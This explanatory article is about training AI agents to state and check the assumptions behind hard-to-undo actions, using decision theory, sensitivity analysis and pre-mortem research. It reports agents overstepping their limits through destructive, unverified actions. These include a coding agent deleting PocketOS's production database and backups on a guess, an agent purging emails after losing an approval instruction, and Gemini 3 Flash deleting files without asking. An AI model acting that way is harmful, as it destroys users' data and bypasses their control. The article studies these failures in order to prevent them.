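# Training AI agents to state the assumptions their decisions depend on before they act

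## What it means for a decision to depend on an assumption

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions through tools, such as running code, editing files, changing database records or sending messages. People instruct agents in ordinary language, which leaves things out, and the agent fills the gaps with assumptions. Most of these do little harm even when they are wrong, but a few determine whether the agent does the right thing. Researchers are trying to train agents to recognise those few and state them before they act.

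Suppose a company asks its agent to clear out old customer records before a software release and then write a report on the work. The agent can delete the records or archive them, which moves them out of the live database but keeps them. Deleting is more thorough, so the agent plans to do that. It assumes that it could restore the records from a backup if the deletion turned out to be a mistake, that the report should be a spreadsheet, and that the release is at six. Nobody has told it any of this, and it has not checked.

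### What an assumption is

An assumption is something an agent treats as true without having established it. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to define "established" precisely. A claim is settled if it holds in every state of the world that could have produced what the agent has seen so far, refuted if it holds in none of them, and open otherwise. An agent makes an assumption when it acts on an open claim as though the evidence had settled it. For example, if an agent has only read a settings file with nightly backups switched on, the claim that a good backup exists is still open, because the backup job could have failed every night for a month.

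Acting on a refuted claim is a different fault. In one of Zhao and colleagues' test tasks, the user asks the agent to delete a folder and says it is empty, but the folder's record shows one item inside. An agent that deletes the folder anyway ignores evidence it already has.

Agents make assumptions about what the user wants when a request is underspecified. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified when the request and the available context together do not determine a single intended sequence of actions. For example, a request to clear out old customer records could mean archiving or deleting them, but it clearly means archiving if the company has a written policy of archiving customer data and never deleting it.

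Developers want agents to make some assumptions. An agent that asked about every gap in the records request would be little use to a busy user. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a commentary on the company's published rules for its models, expects agents to fill in details on their own while controlling side effects in the real world. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models tells them to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but also cautions them against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants.

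### Uncertainty, harm and the choice of action

An assumption is decision-critical if learning the truth could change which action is best, by enough to matter. It is easy to confuse such an assumption with one that is merely doubtful or would merely be harmful if false.

The agent has little idea whether the report should be a spreadsheet. If it knew the manager wanted a document, it would write a document instead. But the assumption is not decision-critical, because converting one into the other takes a minute and a wrong guess would therefore matter little.

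A wrong assumption about the release time would do more harm. If the release is really at five, the clean-up may run past it and the new software will go out on top of the old data, which could be expensive. Yet as long as deleting and archiving take equally long, the agent would start now whichever hour is right. That conclusion depends on the actions available. If the agent could also ask for a later release, the hour would become decision-critical.

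The agent may be more confident in its assumption about the backup than in either of the other two assumptions. But if it is wrong about the backup, deleting the records destroys them permanently, whereas archiving would have kept them at little extra cost. The right choice between deleting and archiving depends on the backup, so even a modest doubt about it can be worth resolving. The level of doubt that justifies checking can be calculated.

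In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) distinguish whether an action can be undone from both the severity of a mistake and a model's confidence. They set three conditions for restoring the exact earlier state: someone must have recorded that state in full, the person or agent responsible must already be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen the changed state or acted on it. The agent's single assumption about the backup therefore contains several assumptions. Restoring even a sound backup can do damage. When Waghmare and Sufi restored whole files from saved copies, they recovered the original contents but lost the edits that somebody else had made in the meantime. Restoring a customer database could lose a day's orders in the same way.

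Agents have destroyed real data by acting on guesses like this. In April 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, and all its backups. The deletion took nine seconds, and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). When the founder later asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, and added "I didn't verify," according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its action, but this guess is consistent with the damage.

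Backups also fail on their own. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* described the loss of a finished season of the Swedish edition of *The Challenge*. The backup system had failed, so the makers had to recut the season from raw footage. The broadcaster blamed "the human factor". What the agent was supposed to be doing on the server remains unreported.

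Some destructive mistakes have little to do with assumptions. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an agent that purged the emails of a safety director at Meta. According to her, the agent had lost her instruction to wait for approval when it summarised its own history. A permission system that kept the instruction outside the model's memory might have prevented this, but better questions would not have. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) likewise separates execution errors, where the model understands the task but carries it out badly, from the risk that the model pursues the wrong goal. To address that risk, OpenAI wants models to work out which actions are "sensitive to assumptions" about the user's intent.

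### Surfacing an assumption

Surfacing an assumption means making it visible to someone who can correct it, either by stating it or by asking about it. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that research a question and write a long answer, sorts their responses to incomplete requests into three groups: the agent asked a question, stated an assumption and went ahead, or gave no sign of having noticed the gap. The agent with the customer records could ask whether the backup works, say that it is relying on the backup and will delete the records shortly, or delete them without saying anything first.

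Under the standard that Zhao and colleagues propose, telling the user about an unsettled claim makes an action acceptable only if the user can still undo the action. An agent that delivers a report as a spreadsheet can say so afterwards and offer a document on request. But telling the user in the final report that a deletion relied on an untested backup is too late if the backup is bad, because the data can't be restored.

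It also matters who hears an assumption, because the manager who made the request probably knows what format the report should take but may know nothing about backups. Agents can go ahead even after an unhelpful answer, as Zhao and colleagues found when they tested agents in a simulated shop where two customers shared a name and postcode. Two of the three newest models in the study (the three were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra) made 14 changes to accounts after raising a doubt about which account was right. Ten of those changes followed an answer that gave no way to tell the two customers apart.

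Agents in use already tell users about some of their uncertainties. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined why Claude Code, the company's programming agent, stops work on its own. In 35% of cases it stopped to offer a choice between approaches, in 13% to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and in 11% to get approval. Claude itself classified the reasons, and the figures don't show whether it stopped at the right moments.

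### The right decision and the model's decision

The facts that would change the right decision can be completely different from the facts that would change a particular model's decision. For example, whether the backup works should determine whether a model deletes or archives, but if a model deletes either way, its decision does not depend on the backup. Another model might delete when the request says "clear out" and archive when it says "tidy up", although the manager meant the same by both.

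Researchers call a question a crux if its answer could change a conclusion. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) has a model propose a question that bears on a future event. It scores the question by how far the price in a prediction market, where people bet on that event, moves when the answer comes in. The score measures changes in belief, so a question can score well even if its answer doesn't change what anybody should do.

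In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) have a model forecast the same event many times, then compare its attempts in pairs to find factual questions on which the two disagree. Their motivating example is a coding agent that skips every input that crashes its program. The agent has decided, without saying so, that the skipped inputs do not matter, and whether to accept its work depends on whether that is true.

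Comparing a model's attempts can miss facts that the right decision depends on. If the model trusts the backup every time, its attempts never disagree about the backup, so the comparison doesn't identify it as a crux, however important it is to the right decision. Market prices, meanwhile, don't show what a particular model relies on. Judging whether an agent asked about the right thing requires knowing which facts matter to the right decision, while explaining why an agent deletes on Monday and archives on Tuesday requires knowing what affects the model's decision.

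A model's written reasoning does not reliably show whether its decision depends on an assumption. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tracked which action a model would choose if forced to decide at successive points in its reasoning. In 99.87% of the 753 decisions where the model also explicitly committed to an action in writing, its preference had settled before the written commitment, typically about 500 tokens (word fragments) earlier.

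### Before acting

"Before acting" here means before a step that is hard to undo. If an agent had to list its assumptions before opening any files, it would have to guess at things it could look up.

Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026), in *Before Agents Decide*, take a distinction from cognitive science that helps here. A pragmatic action advances the task, whereas an epistemic action improves the evidence for a later choice. Turning one face of a Rubik's Cube changes the puzzle; rotating the whole cube in the hand changes nothing about the puzzle but brings a hidden side into view. Liu and colleagues describe three ways for an agent to improve its evidence:

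- It can acquire something it lacks, for instance by reading the backup log or asking the database administrator.
- It can transform what it already has. Sorting the customer records by date of last order might show that some "old" customers bought something last week.
- It can probe, which means making something happen in order to see the result, such as restoring a handful of records into an empty test database.

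To choose among these, Liu and colleagues use a standard rule from decision theory. For each epistemic action, the agent takes the expected value of its later decision once it has the new evidence, and subtracts the value of the resources used to get that evidence. It then compares the results with committing now, which uses no extra resources. Their own claim is about which options go into the rule. For example, an agent without access to a test database cannot choose a trial restore, however well it estimates the restore's value. The paper makes an argument and reports no experiment. It names no existing system that chooses among all three kinds of action and also justifies when to stop.

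An agent can resolve some assumptions by checking them, and then it does not need to state them. *ACCORD* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to order the items on an emailed checklist when the shopping cart already holds three other items from earlier browsing. The request does not mention those items, but the agent can find them by looking in the cart. The ACCORD system pauses the agent before any action that changes something and gathers the information that the action needs. Actions taken to gather information can also cause harm. For example, testing a backup by restoring it into the live database would overwrite current records.

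Few of an agent's steps call for this much care. In Anthropic's sample of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents from late 2025 and early 2026, only 0.8% appeared irreversible by Claude's own classification. Tools with such effects are more common, though. Waghmare and Sufi catalogued 536 tools available to agents and provisionally put 115 in the least recoverable of their five classes, which includes anything that sends content to outsiders.

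The rare step can also come in the middle of routine work. In one test from *AgentAbstain* (2026), the instructions move from archiving particular files to a sweeping deletion. Gemini 3 Flash carried out the deletion without asking, and removed the archive folder it had just created. The agent may have made the assumption behind such a step much earlier. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an agent that makes an unverified assumption early on will build its later steps on it. An agent that accepts the backup setting at the start of the job may no longer treat it as uncertain when it comes to delete.

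### How researchers train and test agents

A rollout is one complete run of a model on a task, from the request to the last action or message. A model's output is partly random, so the same request can lead the model to delete the records in one rollout and archive them in another. Researchers therefore run many rollouts, and Zhao and colleagues used 80 for each model in each condition of their main experiment.

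Fine-tuning means further training a model that already works, usually on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose. For the records task, these might be transcripts in which an agent tests the backup before it deletes anything. The model learns to behave similarly.

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from many of its own attempts, called rollouts. A scoring procedure gives each rollout a number called a reward, and training adjusts the model to make behaviour with higher rewards more likely. Someone has to decide what earns a reward, but doesn't have to write out the ideal transcript.

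A simulated user is a program, usually another language model, that stands in for the person who made the request. It has the missing information and answers the agent's questions. In the shop experiment, DeepSeek V3.2 played the customer. One version of this customer had only the original task instruction. Another also had a street address to give if asked, so asking about the address could help only with that version.

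The reward largely determines what an agent learns about assumptions. Suppose the records task gives one point when the old records are gone and the report is in the right format. Test runs seldom last long enough for anyone to need the backup, so an agent that deletes the records without saying anything scores as well as one that checks first, and finishes sooner. Adding a point for every question would cause the opposite problem, over-asking, in which the agent takes up the manager's time with questions about minor details such as column widths.

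## Calculating which assumptions a decision depends on

A developer who wants to reward a question about the backup more than one about column widths needs to measure how much each assumption matters to the decision. Since the 1960s, decision theorists, who study choice under uncertainty mathematically, have measured this by how much better the agent could expect to do if it learned whether the assumption was true before choosing.

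### Expected utility and the break-even probability

The calculation starts with a number for how good or bad each outcome would be, which decision theorists call the outcome's utility. Suppose deleting the old customer records is worth 10 to the company if the backup works and −200 if it doesn't. Archiving them is worth 4 either way.

The expected utility of an action is its average utility across the possible states of the world, weighted by how probable each state is:

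EU(a) = Σ p(s) × u(a, s)

Here p(s) is the probability of state s, and u(a, s) is the utility of taking action a in that state. The standard rule is to choose the action with the highest expected utility. If the agent is 99% confident in the backup, deleting has an expected utility of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 200 = 7.9. Archiving has an expected utility of 4, so an agent that must choose now should delete.

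The break-even probability is the confidence at which the two actions are equally good. Setting 10p − 200(1 − p) equal to 4 gives p = 204/210, or about 97.1%. An agent that is 95% confident that the backup works should therefore archive.

The same calculation works for any choice between a risky action and a safe one. If the risky action is better by B when the assumption is true and worse by L when it is false, the break-even probability is L / (L + B). In the records example, B is 6 and L is 204, so the agent has to be about 97% sure that the assumption is true before the risky action is the better choice.

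### The value of knowing the truth

Now suppose the agent can ask someone who knows for certain whether the backup works. With probability 0.99 the answer will be yes, and the agent will delete and get 10. Otherwise it will archive and get 4. Before it hears the answer, its expected utility is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 4 = 9.94. If it couldn't ask, its expected utility would be 7.9, so the answer is worth 2.04.

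Decision theorists call this the value of perfect information. For an uncertain fact X, the formula is:

VPI(X) = E[max EU(a | X)] − max EU(a)

To calculate the value of perfect information, the agent picks the best action for each possible answer, averages the results over the answers, and subtracts the result it would expect from the best action without an answer. Boncompte Pons and Guerrero Manzano (2024), in *The value of perfect information for the problem*, trace the idea to a note that Ramsey wrote in 1926. Raiffa and Schlaifer defined the quantity in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), and Howard, in *Information Value Theory* (1966), called the service of an all-knowing informant "clairvoyance".

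*On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* explains that Raiffa and Schlaifer expressed the value as the increase in expected utility, while Howard expressed it as the most that the decision-maker should pay for the answer. Across different decisions, the two measures are sure to rank facts in the same order only if utility is linear, meaning that each extra unit of money is worth as much as the last. The records example assumes linear utility.

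The 2.04 is also the product of a probability and a saving. Learning the truth helps only if the backup has failed, which has a probability of 0.01, and then it saves 204, the difference between 4 and −200. *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis* (Felli and Hazen, 1999) gives the general rule that the value of learning a fact is the probability that it changes the best action, multiplied by the average gain when it does. This lets us state the definition of a decision-critical assumption in numbers. Felli and Hazen would call a decision sensitive to a fact only when the product exceeds some minimum that the decision-maker cares about.

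Knowing whether the agent's other two assumptions are true is worth less. The agent assigns equal probability to a spreadsheet and a document being the right format, and a wrong choice means a loss of 0.5. It will be wrong half the time, so knowing the format is worth 0.25. It also assigns equal probability to the release being at five and at six. Even if an early release would mean a loss of 50 for the company, knowing the hour is worth 0 because it doesn't change what the agent should do.

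Real decisions contain facts like the release time. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) examines the choice among three Swiss sites for burying nuclear waste, judged only by the chance that erosion would expose the waste within a million years. The speed at which the rock is rising strongly affected that chance at every site. But the same site was safest at every speed in the model, so knowing the speed would not change the choice.

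Real checks rarely give perfect information. Suppose the backup log shows only half of the real failures and no false ones. Reading it would prevent half of the expected loss, so it would be worth 1.02. As Straub and colleagues note, the value of perfect information about a fact is an upper limit on the value of any check of that fact. An agent can use this limit to dismiss questions quickly. For example, no inquiry into the report format is worth more than 0.25.

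Boncompte Pons and Guerrero Manzano doubt that such averages suit a decision that someone makes only once. In their textbook example, a company can sell a plot of land for $90,000 or spend $100,000 drilling it, with a one-in-four chance of striking oil worth $800,000. Drilling has the higher expected value, and perfect information is worth $142,500. They think no manager would pay that, because the company could drill and find out for $100,000. They cap the price at $90,000 so that selling the land would cover it even if the land is dry. They acknowledge that a company that drills a dry plot also loses the chance to sell it, so the comparison with drilling is not quite fair. Their doubt about averages is stronger. A developer whose agents clear out records for thousands of companies has good reason to care about the average, but a single company that could lose its customer database may not.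 One way to represent that company is to give the loss a utility well below −200.

### Why the most uncertain assumption may matter least

Many systems that choose questions for language models use a different measure, information gain, which is how much an answer reduces uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. For a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability p, the entropy in bits is:

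H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The entropy of a question with two possible answers is 1 bit when both are equally likely and falls to 0 as one of them becomes certain. A reliable answer removes all of that entropy, so its information gain equals the entropy before asking.

| Assumption | Agent's confidence | Information gain | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The backup works | 99% | 0.08 bits | 2.04 |
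| The report should be a spreadsheet | 50% | 1 bit | 0.25 |
| The release is at six | 50% | 1 bit | 0 |

An agent that ranked its questions by information gain would ask about the backup last. Entropy depends only on probabilities, so the backup would score 0.08 whether the loss was 200 or 2 million. *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information* (Felli and Hazen, 1998) makes this criticism of medical research. It warns that measures based on entropy, or on the chance that a decision will change, can greatly overstate how sensitive the decision is, because the change in payoff is often small.

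Even for a single assumption, entropy and the value of knowing the truth peak at different confidence levels. Entropy is highest when the agent is 50% confident in the backup, where knowing the truth is worth 3. The value is highest at the break-even point of 97.1%, where it reaches 5.83 although the entropy is only 0.19 bits. Straub and colleagues saw a similar effect in a study of a flood basin on the Danube. When they lowered the discount rate, which sets how much future benefits count today, from 2% to 1%, the basin's expected net benefit rose from €6.8 million to €27.7 million. This moved the decision to build so far from its break-even point that the value of learning any of the 14 uncertain inputs fell to practically zero.

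*Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) gives the exact relation between the two measures. For any decision, let V(p) be the expected utility of acting optimally on a belief p. In the records example, V(p) is the larger of 4 and 210p − 200, so its graph is flat up to the break-even point and then climbs steeply. The value of a piece of news is the average of V after the news, minus V before it. Because the graph of V never bends downwards, more information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that uses it correctly.

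Replacing V with negative entropy turns the same formula into information gain. Information gain is therefore the right measure specifically for a forecaster whose payoff is the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome, which is very different from the payoffs of deleting a database.

Current systems still use information gain. *CLAIM* (2026) has several language models answer a request, groups their answers by meaning, and picks the clarifying question that most reduces the entropy across the groups. This is better than measuring uncertainty about the fact itself, because a question about the release time would score zero if the release time didn't change the models' answers. But the method ignores stakes. If the models split evenly between spreadsheets and documents but nearly all chose to delete, it would pick a question about the format over one about deletion. *Uncertainty-Aware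 Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes training a model to ask questions with information gain as the reward, and treats that gain as the utility. *Value of Information* (2026) instead uses Raiffa and Schlaifer's calculation, on the grounds that simpler rules ignore the stakes, and compares the result with the cost of asking.

### Changing one assumption at a time

A simpler test, called one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis, needs no probabilities. The agent supposes that one assumption is false, keeps everything else as expected, and checks whether the best action changes. In the records example, this correctly rules out the release time, but it flags the format and the backup equally, because a different answer to either would change what the agent does.

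Felli and Hazen's 1999 paper shows how misleading such tests can be. They re-examined a published analysis of treatments for a throat cancer. The original researchers had varied the inputs one or two at a time and judged the choice of treatment sensitive to five of them. The best treatment offered 108 extra weeks of life, adjusted for quality, and knowing any one of the five inputs exactly would have added less than 1.3 weeks. The single most valuable input to know, the chance of disease-free survival after radiation, was not among the five.

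The test can also miss assumptions that matter. Suppose the agent's 99% confidence comes from two independent copies of the records, each of which exists with probability 0.9. Either copy is enough to restore the records, and the chance that both are missing is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. The agent first supposes that copy A is missing and assumes that copy B exists. Deleting is still worth 10, so the choice doesn't change. The same happens when it supposes that B is missing, so by this test, the decision depends on neither copy.

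Yet learning only whether copy A exists is worth 1.5. With probability 0.9 it exists, and the agent deletes and gets 10. With probability 0.1 it is missing, and the agent's confidence that it could restore the records drops to 90%. That is below the break-even point, so the agent archives and gets 4. The average is 9.4, which is 1.5 more than 7.9. The one-at-a-time test goes wrong because it treats copy B as certain when the agent is only 90% sure of it.

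Changing one assumption at a time tests a smaller share of the possible combinations as the number of assumptions grows. Ten yes-or-no assumptions can combine in 1,024 ways, and changing each one in turn from a starting point tests only 11 of them. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) uses geometry to show that, for ten inputs that vary continuously, the method leaves more than 99.75% of the possible combinations unexplored. The method is adequate if the model is linear, so that each input has the same effect whatever the values of the others. The paper also reviews 280 highly cited papers from many fields. About a third of them used one-at-a-time methods, and the reviewers could confirm that the model was linear in fewer than a tenth of the 280.

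Saltelli and colleagues recommend varying all the inputs together. The best-known measure of this kind, due to Sobol', is the share of the variation in an outcome Y that comes from one input Xᵢ:

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

The numerator measures how far the average outcome moves as Xᵢ changes. The total index, which *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (2014) credits to Homma and Saltelli, also counts the input's effects in combination with other inputs. It equals the Sobol' index only if the input's effect is simply added to the effects of the other inputs, as *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) explains. For the outcome of deleting the records, each copy has a Sobol' index of about 9% and a total index of about 91%. The gap shows that most of the variation comes from the two copies being missing together, which the one-at-a-time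 test does not cover.

Sobol' indices have a different weakness. They measure an input's effect on the outcome, not on the choice. If an early release means a loss of 50, the release time accounts for about 59% of the variation in the outcome of deleting, yet knowing it is worth nothing because it wouldn't change the choice. Straub and colleagues show that the index matches an input's share of the total value of information when losses grow with the square of the error, as they might for an engineer choosing how large to build something. The index may be a poor guide in other cases. The value of information avoids both problems because it averages over everything the agent is unsure of and counts only changes in the choice.

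### Why the values do not add up

Learning about both copies is worth 2.04, the same as learning directly whether the agent could restore the records. Learning about either copy alone is worth 1.5, so the two separate values add up to 3, more than the value of learning about both.

The sum is too high because one answer can make the other unnecessary. If copy A exists, the agent will delete whatever it learns about B, so asking about B is worth nothing. If A is missing, the agent will archive unless it learns that B exists. There is a 90% chance that B does exist, and deleting is then worth 6 more than archiving, so asking about B is worth 5.4. A is missing a tenth of the time, so asking about B adds 0.54 on average, which is the difference between 2.04 and 1.5. The agent should therefore ask about one copy first, and about the other only if the first is missing.

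Chen and Waggoner call pieces of information like these substitutes, since each is worth less once the agent has the other. Complements are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Their example of complements involves a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella. Temperature alone helps only a little in predicting rain, and so does the dew point, the temperature at which moisture condenses out of the air. But rain is much more likely when the two are close. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) gives an extreme case, estimating whether two random bits differ. Either bit alone is worth 0, and the pair is worth 1/4 on that paper's scale.

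Complements are also easy to find in an agent's work. Suppose an agent's only possible backup exists with probability 0.9 and, independently, the agent has permission to restore it with probability 0.9. It needs both to undo a deletion, so its confidence that it can do so is 81%, and it plans to archive. If it learns only that the backup exists, its confidence rises to 90%, still below the 97.1% it needs to delete, so it archives anyway. Learning only that it has permission has the same effect, so each answer alone is worth 0. With both answers, the agent can delete in 81% of cases and gain 6 each time, so the pair is worth 4.86, but an agent that valued its questions one at a time would ask neither.

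Chen and Waggoner prove that choosing questions on a limited budget is harder when the questions are complements than when they are substitutes. For substitutes, efficient procedures can find a set worth at least 63% of the best possible set. For complements, any procedure that guarantees a fixed share of the best value needs an exponential number of evaluations in the worst case. An agent with ten assumptions can still check all 45 pairs.

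This calculation depends on whether the assumptions are independent. If the two copies sit on the same disk, they will probably be lost together, and the second adds little to the 90% chance of having one. PocketOS, for example, lost its database and its backups together. At 90%, deleting is worth −11, so the agent should archive instead.

### Using rough numbers

The method needs payoffs, probabilities and a full list of options. An agent at work rarely has any of these, so it has to estimate. The manager's request, for example, doesn't include the figure of 200 for losing the records. In a test, researchers can supply the numbers. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) presents Ask2Decide, a benchmark that poses each decision as an optimisation problem, so that a solver can compute exactly how much each missing fact could change the best decision.

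Rough estimates are often enough to show which question matters most. Suppose the agent knows only that the backup works with a probability between 95% and 99.5%, that losing the records is worth between −1,000 and −100, and that archiving them is worth between 3 and 5. Whatever the true figures within those ranges, knowing whether the backup works is worth at least 0.005 × 103, or about 0.5. Knowing the format is worth at most 0.25, which is its value when the agent's guess is 50/50. So the agent should check the backup first, even though the same ranges don't settle whether to delete or archive, since the right choice is different at opposite ends of them.

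Felli and Hazen handled the rough numbers in the cancer study by turning ranges into probability distributions. For most inputs, they put the peak at the published estimate and 95% of the probability inside the published range. They then ran simulations to calculate the value of knowing each input.

Ranges help less when the agent is almost certain. Raising its confidence in the backup from 99% to 99.9% cuts the value of knowing the truth from 2.04 to 0.204, which is less than the value of knowing the format. An agent that says 99.9% when it should say 99% will therefore ask about the format first. Small errors near certainty matter more here than large errors in the middle, because with the original payoffs, knowing about the backup is worth more than knowing the format at any confidence from 5% to 99.8%.

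A missing option can also distort the result. Suppose the agent could export the old records to a new file and then delete them, which would be worth 9 whether or not the backup works. If the agent has to choose now, this is better than archiving or deleting at once. Learning whether the backup works is still useful, because a working backup would make the export unnecessary, but the value of that information falls from 2.04 to 0.99. An agent that never thought of the export would overvalue asking about the backup and choose a worse action.

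The assumption most worth checking may concern an action the agent has already rejected. In an invented example from Straub and colleagues, an engineer chooses among three protection systems, such as flood defences, and the middle-priced one has the best expected result. Learning that system's exact strength is worth €81,000, but learning the cheapest system's exact strength is worth €459,000, because the engineer would buy the cheapest one instead if it proved strong enough. An agent that listed only the assumptions behind its own plan would omit the one about the cheapest system's strength.

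## Listing assumptions before acting

An agent can calculate how much an assumption matters only after listing it. In the records example, the agent has to notice that it is relying on a backup before it can work out that knowing about the backup is worth 2.04. Project managers, intelligence analysts and military planners face the same problem and have developed procedures for writing down what everyone takes for granted.

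### How people list their assumptions

*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes a meeting that a team holds before a project starts. The leader briefs the team on the plan, then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. For a few minutes, each person writes down every reason they can think of for the failure. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out a different reason until the leader has recorded them all. Afterwards, the project manager reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

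For the records task, the leader might announce that the company has permanently lost its customer data. Somebody would probably suggest that the backup had failed, even if nobody had thought to list "the backup works" as an assumption.

Klein wanted to make it safe for people to criticise a plan. In one session, about software for planning military air campaigns, a team member who had said nothing at the long kickoff meeting pointed out that an algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops in the field. The developers already had a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it. An agent working alone has no colleagues to offend, so it may not get this benefit, but it could still help to tell the agent to assume its plan has failed and explain why, instead of asking whether the plan might fail.

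Intelligence analysts use a key assumptions check, which starts from a conclusion. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009) sets out four steps:

1. The analysts write down their current conclusion where everyone can see it.
2. They list every premise, stated or unstated, that has to be true for the conclusion to hold.
3. They challenge each premise, asking why it must be true and whether it would hold under all conditions.
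4. They keep only the premises that the conclusion needs, and consider what information would undermine each one.

The primer's worked example is the 2002 sniper attacks around Washington, when many people assumed that a lone white man in a white van was responsible. The killers were two Black men in a blue car.

RAND, an American research institute, developed assumption-based planning for the US Army. In *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), Dewar tells planners to look for assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force a significant change to the plan, and vulnerable if a plausible event could make it fail during the plan's lifetime.

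Planners then choose signposts for each of these assumptions. A signpost is Dewar's term for an event or threshold that would show that the assumption was becoming less safe. For instance, if a nightly backup file is suddenly half its usual size, the agent should stop trusting the backup. Planners also choose shaping actions, which help the assumption to hold, such as running a fresh backup. They choose hedging actions to prepare for its failure, such as exporting the old records before deleting them.

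Dewar's two tests roughly match the two parts of the value of information, the size of a loss and its probability. But if planners apply the load-bearing test to one assumption at a time, they can overlook both of two backup copies, because losing either one alone does no harm. One-at-a-time sensitivity analysis has the same problem.

### What the experiments measured

Klein supports the pre-mortem with an often-quoted figure from a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, writing that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". *The premortem*, a review of the evidence, explains that people in the study who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons, so their result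 does not show that people identified reasons more correctly. An agent that listed 13 assumptions instead of 10 would match the 30% figure even if the three extra assumptions were about trivial details such as column widths.

The same review describes an experiment by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in which 178 students in five conditions assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. The pre-mortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons did. After the students proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the pre-mortem group. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before, and ratings of a plan on paper can't show whether they were.

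Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar effect with 53 students considering a plan for a university's response to a possible security breach. Confidence fell more after a pre-mortem than after students imagined that the plan had succeeded or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, they found no significant difference between individual and group pre-mortems, but with so few people they could easily have missed a real one.

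Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) compared the quality of results from pre-mortems and brainstorming. According to *The premortem*, they gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, in teams of four to six, 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new kind of fuse. Some teams brainstormed and others did a pre-mortem. Senior academics then scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The pre-mortem teams found significantly more risks that the panel rated both creative and plausible, and suggested better changes to the plan. They were also better at finding the unexpected risks that planners had missed in the real case behind the exercise. However, the study had only 17 to 25 teams, and nobody carried out the revised plans.

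In *Premortem light* (2016), 48 members of Michigan Tech's military officer training programme actually carried out their plans. Small teams attempted six unfamiliar field challenges, using a shortened pre-mortem for half of them and their usual way of checking a plan for the rest. With the pre-mortem, they made statistically fewer errors and were less likely to fixate on one approach, and the course took no longer overall. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring better decisions, although it tested only a few dozen cadets on a challenge course.

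Practitioners are more enthusiastic. The former leader of a team that reviewed American military concepts reports in an Atlantic Council article that, across a couple of dozen reviews, the team always learned something new from a pre-mortem. That is a weak test, and there was no comparison with another method.

Evaluations of structured techniques in intelligence work give less reason for confidence. Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016), in a RAND study, found that American agencies did little to evaluate the techniques systematically. Among the intelligence reports they reviewed, those that used the techniques generally covered a broader range of possible outcomes, but this does not show that they were more accurate. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) ran a randomised experiment with 50 intelligence analysts on a different technique, analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts judge each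 piece of evidence against several explanations. Analysts trained in the technique skipped some of its steps. The evidence that it reduced bias was mixed, and it may have increased errors. The key assumptions check could still work, but it needs to be tested separately.

### Using past errors to criticise a plan

The simplest method is to ask the model what could go wrong with its plan. A model can nearly always name a problem, such as that the network might drop, a file might be corrupt, or the manager might have meant a different release. But the plan alone gives little evidence of which problems occur in the agent's environment, and the question sets no limit on how many it should list. *PreFlect* (Wang, Cao et al., 2026) warns that such criticism becomes speculative and can introduce new mistakes.

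Their system, PreFlect, gives the model a record of past errors. To build it, the researchers ran an agent three times on each of a set of training tasks and kept the tasks where some runs succeeded and others failed. A language model compared the runs to find mistakes in planning that explained the difference. After merging similar mistakes and removing narrow ones by hand, the researchers had three types:

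- The agent fails to check a possible answer against every condition in the request.
- It picks a tool that can't do the job.
- It checks the content of its sources too superficially.

Each type of mistake comes with examples of runs that avoided it and runs that made it. Before the agent acts, a reviewer checks its plan against these types and revises the plan if it matches one. If the agent gets stuck later, it makes a new plan, which goes through the same review.

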